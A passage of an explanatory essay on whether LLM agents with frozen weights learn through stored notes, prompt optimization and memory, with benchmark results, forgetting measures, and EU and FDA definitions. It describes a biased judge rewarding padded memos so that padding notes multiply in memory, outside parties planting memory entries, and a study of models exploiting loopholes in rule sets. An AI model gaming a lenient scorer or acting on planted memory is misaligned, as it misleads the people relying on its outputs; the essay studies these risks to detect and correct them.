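| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
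| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

Mem0 extracts short facts after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. With GPT-5.4, it has the same gain as the full history. Its reward is lower, but the difference is well within the margin of error. So the abstract's claim is fair for the notepad and for ACE, but not clearly for Mem0. ACE did much better in the paper that introduced it.

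The two columns can also rank systems very differently. On a task about medical studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest reward. It had done so badly without the notepad that it had a lot of room to improve.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the total gains with GPT-5.4, in each task's own points:

| Task | Full history | Mem0 | ACE |
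|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping radio transmitters from 90 scans | 26.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Answering questions about a database | 8.3 | 12.9 | 2.4 |
| Working in one codebase | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so the agent has to keep reporting channels that it saw many scans ago. The scans are short, the whole history fits in the prompt, and any summary risks dropping a channel. In the database task, a few facts about the tables are worth more than the queries that revealed them, and Mem0 did better than the full history. (The codebase results are too noisy to rank.)

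This partly explains why the papers disagree about raw episodes. Raw episodes did well when most of a short history fitted in the prompt, and less well in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, where the agent needed advice that carried over to different tasks and websites. For the contract company, notes are probably the better choice because full reviews are so long. If a contract and its memo run to 30,000 tokens, the token allowance in the Apple experiment would hold two old reviews or several hundred notes.

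A model can misuse its history even when that history is complete. In a sales-forecasting task, one agent concluded after a round that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. One round later it concluded the opposite and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Asawa and colleagues attribute the reversal to the agent giving the latest result more weight than years of earlier demand.

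### How errors persist

A bad note affects fewer contracts than a bad line in the task prompt, so people may take longer to notice it. The note can also influence a memo that the system then uses to write another note.

Models can follow a stored attempt even when it failed. In AppWorld, storing only successful attempts, instead of the best attempts, which include failures, raised the success rate by 11 to 16 points, depending on what happened when memory ran out of space. The successes-only memory also held at most one attempt per task, which left room for more tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from not imitating failures. On xarray, storing the best attempts did slightly better than storing only successes, perhaps because successes were rare and a failed fix still shows how the code works.

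Turning a failure into a lesson seems safer than storing the failed attempt itself. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to the memory on WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, improved from 46.5% to 49.7%, while the method that stores workflows fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A lesson can state what to avoid, but a workflow copied from a failed attempt looks like one from a successful attempt, so the model may repeat it.

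Sorting failures from successes requires a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. The judge in ReasoningBank agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time. If it mislabels successes and failures at the same rate and the agent succeeds on half its tasks, about 27% of the "strategies to repeat" come from failures. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping true labels at random, and found that the agent's success rate was similar with judges between 70% and 90% accurate.

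That is reassuring about random mistakes, but not about a biased judge. In the contract pipeline, the padded memo that misses the lock-in gets a 9, so the call that writes notes treats it as a success. It might then write the note "Explain each risk in the terms of the playbook." Storing only successes doesn't keep this note out, because the inflated score marked the memo as a success.

Such notes can also multiply. Suppose the store holds 100 notes, one of which encourages padding. Each review retrieves one note at random and follows it, and the program adds a similar note if the judge passes the memo. The judge passes 90% of padded memos and 60% of honest ones. If P is the number of padding notes and H the number of honest ones, P grows 1.5 times as fast as H in relative terms, which gives

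P = (H/99)^1.5

Ignoring chance, padding notes make up about 3% of the store when it reaches 1,000 notes and about 9% when it reaches 10,000. If the judge passed both kinds of memo equally often, the share would stay at 1%. Real retrieval isn't random, so the share will rise faster among contracts for which the search favours padding notes. Best-of-n would also speed up the rise, since a padded draft would then compete directly with honest ones.

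A faulty scorer can also keep good work out of the store. The last task in one of the database sequences was to report the number of loans on Gold and Non-Gold cards, in no particular order. The grader required the Non-Gold row first, so it rejected attempts with the right counts that listed Gold first. If another task had followed, a store of successes would have contained nothing from this one, and a store that also kept failures might have taught the agent to guess the order the grader accepts.

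Some entries are right when the system writes them and become wrong later. In the database task by Asawa and colleagues, the migration made every stored table name out of date. They report that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Memory can therefore lower performance. In the benchmark's poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a total of 317 points when it started each hand afresh and 115 when it kept a notepad. It earned 340 with its full history, so the loss came from the notes, not from memory in general.

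Anyone whose text reaches the call that writes memory entries, including the other side in a negotiation, may be able to plant one.

*Memento-Skills* tracks how often each skill succeeds and tests a revised skill before keeping it, two defences that a plain list of notes lacks. Both catch a skill that plainly fails. But during ordinary contract work, the same judge would produce both the success rate and the test result, so the padding note would pass the test and have one of the highest success rates in the store.

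The company therefore needs to be able to act on a lawyer's verdict that arrives weeks after the review. It can store each note with the contract it came from and the identifiers of the older notes that were in the prompt when it was written. If the lawyer finds that a memo scored 9 in March missed the lock-in, the company can easily delete the note from that review. It can also use the identifiers to find the later notes it influenced, so that the lawyer can check them before they are used to review another contract.

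## Whether a system with frozen weights learns

Suppose the company replaces the padding note with the lawyer's correction, and the pipeline catches more lock-in clauses over the next hundred memos. The model's weights haven't changed. Has the pipeline learned something, or does it just have better notes?

The argument that it has learned rests on four premises:

1. A pipeline's behaviour depends on its weights and its stored state.
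2. Feedback changes the stored state.
3. The change persists and affects new tasks.
4. A system that improves in this way learns.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which is already implicit in the notation π(y | x; θ, c). Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, points out that two copies of one model can behave like entirely different agents if their contexts differ.

The second premise fails for best-of-n, and for any optimizer that would have written much the same prompt whatever the scores were.

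The fourth premise is about what "learning" means. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines a program as learning if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. The definition doesn't mention weights, but it requires a choice of measure. A pipeline that has come to pad every memo has learned if the measure is the judge's score, but has adapted without learning if the measure is task quality.

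That leaves the third premise, a factual claim that is harder to meet than it looks because a working pipeline rarely gets the same kind of task for long.

### Learning and forgetting in four task streams

Chen and colleagues, at the Montreal research institute Mila and Google DeepMind, tested what happens when an agent's tasks change. All their agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, with its weights fixed. The tasks came from three benchmarks: BIRD (answering questions by querying a database), BFCL (carrying out a user's requests by calling software functions) and ScienceWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory). They arranged the tasks into four streams, each divided into blocks of 50 training tasks.

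| Stream | What changes | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The database | Formula 1, a coding community, medical records |
| Workflow | The right procedure | Incomplete requests, complete requests |
| Domain | The whole environment | ScienceWorld, complete requests, Formula 1 |
| Compound | All of these in turn | Coding community, Formula 1, incomplete requests, complete requests |

The agent was supposed to ask the user for the missing detail when a request was incomplete, but it lost marks for asking when the request was complete. Nobody told the agent when a new block began, and its only feedback after each task was whether it had succeeded.

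The study compared ReasoningBank's retrieved memories, GEPA's shared strategy section and Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent edits the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code. Meta-Harness keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks from the current block. At the end of each block, the researchers froze the state and tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream, with eight runs per task.

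Plasticity measures how much the agent gains on a group of tasks during that group's own block. Let A[t, k] be the success rate on group k with the stored state as it stood after t tasks, and B_k the rate with the starting state. If the block for group k ends at τ_k, then

P_k = A[τ_k, k] − B_k

Stability measures how much the group suffers while the agent works on other things. It combines interference, I_k, which is the average drop below the starting rate before the group's block begins, with forgetting, F_k, which is the drop from the end of the block to the end of the stream, T:

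F_k = max(0, A[τ_k, k] − A[T, k])

S_k = −(I_k + F_k)

In the topic stream, for example, GEPA's score on the Formula 1 questions rose 7.5 points during their block, then fell 9.5 points by the end of the stream, finishing 2.0 points below where it started. Its plasticity for that group is therefore 7.5 and its stability is −9.5.

The next table gives the average results in percentage points. The starting state succeeded on 62.0% of tasks on average.

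| | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gain, topic stream | 0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Final gain, workflow stream | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Final gain, domain stream | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Final gain, compound stream | 2.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean final gain | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Mean plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Mean stability | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

So the third premise holds for three of the streams, though the gains are small, and it fails for the topic stream.

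GEPA interferes with new tasks because it applies its advice to every task. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, its prompt contained rules about exploring the data and testing queries. The agent then ran lookups on incomplete requests when it should have asked the user, so its success rate on them was 6.8 points below the starting rate before any had appeared in the stream.

GEPA also forgets, because its later rewrites cut earlier advice. In the next block of the same stream, it condensed 3,386 characters of database advice to 1,034, and by the end it had lost its 4.0-point gain on Formula 1. In the domain stream, however, it happened to keep its old sections word for word and add new ones below, and it forgot nothing.

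Forgetting was worst when similar tasks needed opposite behaviour. In the workflow stream, GEPA learned to ask for missing details and came to do so on 29.8% of incomplete requests. After the block of complete requests, that share had fallen to 11.2%, and a gain of 15.5 points had shrunk to 2.5.

ReasoningBank never rewrites its old memories, yet its gain on incomplete requests in that stream fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. By the end, 52% of those requests retrieved a memory from the block of complete ones. The two kinds of request get such similar scores in the search step that no similarity threshold can separate them. The contract company would have the same trouble if two clients sent near-identical agreements and only one wanted to be asked questions before getting a memo, so it would need to label each note with the client.

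Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA fits this well, with the highest plasticity and the lowest stability. Meta-Harness fits less well. It can edit the most, yet it gained the least during its own blocks and was slightly less stable than ReasoningBank. Its validation test explains part of this. The test rejected at least half of the proposed edits in the topic and workflow streams, and removing it lowered stability from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream.

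Some of the trade-off also comes from how the scores are calculated. The success rate at the end of a block is used to calculate both plasticity and forgetting, so a measurement that is too high by chance increases both. Stability can't be positive, and random error would push it slightly below zero even for an agent that never changed. These errors aren't negligible, since the starting state averaged 50.7% on the Formula 1 questions in one stream and 52.5% in another.

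When researchers train weights, they often mix the tasks to prevent forgetting. Mixing them in the compound stream cut GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the rules for all four groups had to share the limited space in one prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports a similar contrast inside neural networks, which learn better from their context when related examples appear together, but better in their weights when the examples are shuffled. Mixing doesn't always hurt systems that rely on stored state, though, since Meta-Harness did slightly better with mixed tasks and ReasoningBank did about the same.

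### What the weights already hold

A sceptic can accept these gains and still object that stored text only brings out abilities the weights already hold. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) formalise this idea in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt. They assume that the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and find that in-context learning is then more about identifying the task than learning it.

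Suppose a model learned two habits in training, summarizing a contract and listing its risks, and starts out 90% likely to summarize. If each example in the prompt is three times as probable under the risk-listing habit, the two habits are equally likely after two examples, and the model is 90% likely to list risks after four. Its behaviour has changed almost completely, although it could already list risks before it saw the examples.

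Facts are different, because a note can hold information that the weights could not. For example, a lawyer might record that one client wants 47 days' warning of every renewal, a requirement that no training text contained. The company can check whether the number in its memos comes from the stored note by changing the note to 52 days. If the memos then give 52, the number came from the note.

The objection is stronger for skills. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compares what a model can achieve with and without weight updates. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated sets of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions. A model proposes plans for scoring well under the rules, and a simulator scores them. When a plan exploits a loophole, the program adds a patch that forbids it, and the search continues. The main measure is the share of known loopholes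 that a method finds.

One method used reinforcement learning to change the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Three others kept the weights frozen and were allowed the same number of plans. Best-of-n generated all its plans at once, without any patches. IterPrompt put the growing list of patches in the model's prompt, and EvoPrompt had a language model combine and vary earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes found.

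| Method | Historical rules (32) | Invented rules (20) | Rules of fictional worlds (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, which come from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. If each historical rule set has ten known loopholes, as the airline example does, reinforcement learning found 196 of 320 and best-of-n found 172. But EvoPrompt was slightly ahead on the invented rules, and both EvoPrompt and best-of-n were well ahead on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues' claim that search without weight updates "cannot match" reinforcement learning is therefore too strong for the invented and fictional rules.

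The researchers' strongest evidence for weight updates comes from a transfer test. The best version of the model trained only on historical rules beat direct training by more than 15 points on each of the other sets. That would put it at about 67%, above every frozen method. The researchers picked that version from several after seeing the results, so some of its lead may be luck. The frozen methods also had no comparable practice on historical rules. Still, the result suggests that training on one set of rules can store a skill in the weights that works on others.

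IterPrompt, the frozen method with the clearest stored state, did worse than best-of-n on two of the three sets. For this kind of search, keeping a list of closed loopholes apparently helped less than making a wide range of fresh attempts.

The sceptic's argument also applies to weight updates. If bringing out existing knowledge doesn't count as learning, some of what researchers call training doesn't count either, because reinforcement learning can only reward plans that the model produces. In the drug patent case, the trained model found loopholes in roughly the order that US authorities had closed them, in 2003 and 2013, and then moved on to reforms that Congress has only debated. The model may have read about all of these reforms during its original training, though Liu and colleagues see a sign of novelty in the result.

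### Finite context

Prompts have limited room, and a program can delete a note instantly. Letta concedes that even the largest context windows hold only about a million tokens, and that models reason less well as the window fills. It also argues that just adding raw experience to the prompt is a poor approximation of learning, because people refine and compress their memories.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, estimates how quickly an agent's permanent notes would fill its context window. The post assumes a million-token window with half reserved for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days. The post calls this close to a worst case, since most notes could point to longer documents on disk. It predicts that a newer model with a larger window will take over the notes and compress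 them.

A system with limited capacity can still learn. GEPA gained 7.5 points on the Formula 1 questions and later lost them, much as a student can learn French and forget it. Weights also have limited capacity, and training them on new tasks can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Text is safer in one respect, because the company can restore a deleted rule exactly if someone kept a copy.

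Finite space limits what a frozen system can learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and predicts that only the next model will bring real gains in intelligence. Someone who thinks learning must eventually make the learner more generally capable could therefore accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

### Who does the learning

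If an engineer studies a pipeline's failures and rewrites its prompt, it seems natural to say that the engineer has learned and the pipeline has only received the result. An optimizer is a program that does the same job, so perhaps the optimizer is the learner.

The same reasoning would imply that neural networks don't learn, because during training a separate program computes how each weight should change and then changes it. People still say that the network learned to translate, because the network ends up with the ability. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the procedure f that updates stored state, which they call the evolver, from the policy that f changes (the rule that assigns probabilities to outputs).

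The system's boundary therefore needs to be stated, because a pipeline can learn on its own if it includes the optimizer but otherwise needs outside help. The boundary also determines whether a stronger model's knowledge counts as outside help when that model writes the edits, as in the AIDE² experiment.

Having learned is also different from still learning. If the company installs an optimized prompt on a fresh pipeline and switches the optimizer off, the pipeline benefits from the earlier optimization but won't improve with further use. Similarly, the language model inside it learned a great deal during training and stopped learning when training ended.

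### Conditioning and implicit weight changes

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct objection in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*. They argue that agents with frozen weights can look up past experience but cannot learn from it, because their policy never changes.

Whether the policy changes depends on whether we count the notes c as part of the input or part of the system. If they are part of the input, the policy is π(y | x, c; θ), which stays fixed. If they are part of the system, the policy is π(y | x; θ, c), which changes with every note that affects an output. Both describe the same computation, so no experiment can show which is correct. The second description is the useful one for a lawyer who sends in a contract and never sees the notes.

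Some researchers have tried to answer the objection from inside the model, by showing that text in a prompt acts like a weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, have the most general result. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention layer gathers information from the prompt and passes a list of numbers to a small network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the list for a question on its own and a_C the list when the prompt also contains the context C. With the context present, the small network computes W·a_C. It would get the same result without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where

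ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose W doubles the first number and triples the second, a is (1, 0), and the context changes a to (1, 1). The network then computes (2, 3). The formula gives a ΔW whose only non-zero entry is a 3, which adds three times the first number to the second output. Applying W + ΔW to the original (1, 0) also gives (2, 3).

The equality is exact. Dherin and colleagues confirmed it in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also compared the implicit weight changes with those from real training on the same examples. Both sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

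The paper specifies that no computer performs the update and that the actual weights stay the same. It describes the implicit changes as steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, but acknowledges that any sequence of changes can be written that way with a suitably chosen loss. The result holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights.

One fixed update also doesn't reproduce the effect of the context for every question. In the example, a question with the list (0, 1) gets (0, 3) from both W and W + ΔW, so that question would need its own update. Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context by fitting one update to up to 100 questions, but they tried this only on a single-layer model with the same simple kind of task.

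Follow-up work has extended the mathematics more than the evidence. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), which shares three authors with the original paper, covers modern multi-layer designs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) tests its version on linear regression and leaves models trained on language to future work. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) had already criticized earlier theories that equate in-context learning with gradient descent. They argued that those theories relied on unrealistic assumptions and found that, in real language models, the two processes respond differently to the order of the examples. Their criticism doesn't affect the exact equality that Dherin and colleagues later showed, but it gives reason to doubt that the equality explains how language models learn from a prompt.

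The equality between a prompt and a weight change weakens the claim that text cannot do what a weight change does. But if every prompt amounts to a weight change, even a request for the time does, so the equality can't be used to distinguish learning from ordinary reading. Changing the actual weights isn't sufficient for learning either, since adding random noise to them would teach a model nothing. A system learns when feedback produces a change that lasts and helps with new tasks. A system with frozen weights can meet that standard, but a call that reads a prompt and stores nothing does not.

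Some definitions are looser. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. By that definition, a model can learn even within a single call, although it keeps nothing afterwards.

### Text, weights or both

Researchers who accept that both kinds of learning exist still disagree about which to build on. Letta favours text, which people can read, edit, restore and move to a newer model. It predicts that memories will outlast any particular model. Letta has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the evidence on portability is encouraging, since the prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also gave GPT-4.1 mini most of the possible gain. Letta also expects future agents to move some memories from text into weights to save computation.

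In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose designing agents from the start to combine memory with weight updates. Their agent has a core model, a small working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. It learns quickly by storing and retrieving memories. Occasionally, between tasks, it replays these memories and trains the core model on the useful parts. They argue that a model with frozen weights can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work, while a model that trains constantly forgets. They say rare updates would reduce the forgetting but not eliminate it. This is a position paper with no experiments, so the best evidence for the combination is still the Apple study of memory and GRPO, where the extra gain over memory alone was small and uncertain.

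Ren and colleagues store memory in weights. Their system, TMEM, works normally until its context reaches a set length. The model then writes question-and-answer pairs about what has happened, and the program trains a small set of added weights on those pairs and clears the context. The table shows scores out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers on two tests of memory for long conversations. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-4B and then Qwen3-8B.

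| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3, 18.5 | 5.3, 3.5 |
| Written summaries | 20.7, 24.3 | 36.5, 31.7 |
| Retrieved notes | 25.7, 20.9 | 29.2, 29.0 |
| TMEM | 25.7, 26.8 | 41.2, 41.9 |

TMEM was clearly better than retrieved notes on LongMemEval-S. On LoCoMo the two tied for the smaller model, and TMEM led by about 2.5 points for the larger one. Both models are small, and bigger models might make better use of notes.

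TMEM still depends on text. When the researchers trained the added weights on the raw conversation instead of question-and-answer pairs, the smaller model's score on LongMemEval-S fell from 41.2 to 10.4. Any detail the pairs leave out is lost once the program clears the context, a weakness Ren and colleagues also find in summaries. The added weights also start from zero in each new episode, so a ReasoningBank note lasts longer than anything TMEM has learned.

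### "Adaptiveness" and "locked" algorithms

The question of when a system counts as changing also arises in law. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory recitals explain adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use. Neither passage mentions weights. Because the definition uses the word "may", a system that never changes can still be an AI system.

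The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, made a related distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper. A locked algorithm gives "the same result each time the same input is applied to it" and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA doesn't regulate the contract company, but a hospital could run a similar pipeline on patient records. The table applies both definitions as written, and neither body has ruled on these cases.

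| Pipeline | Adaptive under the EU definition? | Locked under the FDA definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with fixed prompts and settings | No | Not strictly, because random draws can change the result |
| The same pipeline with all randomness removed | No | Yes |
| Prompt optimized before release, then fixed | No | Yes, if the results are repeatable |
| Notes added and reused after each review | Probably | No |
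| Prompt edits that an engineer approves each month | Unclear | At most between edits |

A manufacturer therefore can't call a pipeline locked just because its model is frozen. The fourth pipeline changes with use even if its weights never change. The FDA's definition is also stricter than it needs to be for language models, since random sampling from fixed probabilities is not learning.

The EU Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. The padding note is an example of that risk. Reviewing commercial contracts for a private company probably isn't a high-risk use under the Act, but the same fault could arise in a high-risk system. The Act also lets a provider plan certain changes and document them in the original assessment, so that they don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA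 has a similar policy for medical devices. A plan that covers only new versions of the model would miss most of the changes a pipeline like this makes.

### What to version and retest

If the stored state can learn, the model's version number no longer identifies the system. The company should save these together and give the whole set one version number:

- the task prompt, the judge prompt and the settings
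- the store of notes, with the search model and any trained selector that retrieves them
- any added weights, such as those TMEM trains
- the optimizer's own instructions and its rule for accepting edits
- the tools and permissions available to each call
- the labels used for tuning

Each memo should carry that version number, so that the company can later recreate the conditions that produced it.

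Retesting only the contracts that prompted a change would miss interference and forgetting. If the optimizer has spent a month on supply agreements, the company should also test the leases it reviewed last year and the employment contracts it plans to take on next. When it switches to a new model, it should repeat these tests with the old notes in place, because models differ in how they use notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant note that another model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up.

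These tests can require many runs. GEPA's prompt from ScienceWorld lowered success on complete requests by 5.5 points, from about 79%. Detecting a drop that size with 80% probability takes roughly 930 independent runs of each version, though running both on the same contracts can reduce the number. The company can't do that many runs after every new note. It could instead collect notes for a week, test them as a batch, and keep using last week's version until the batch passes.
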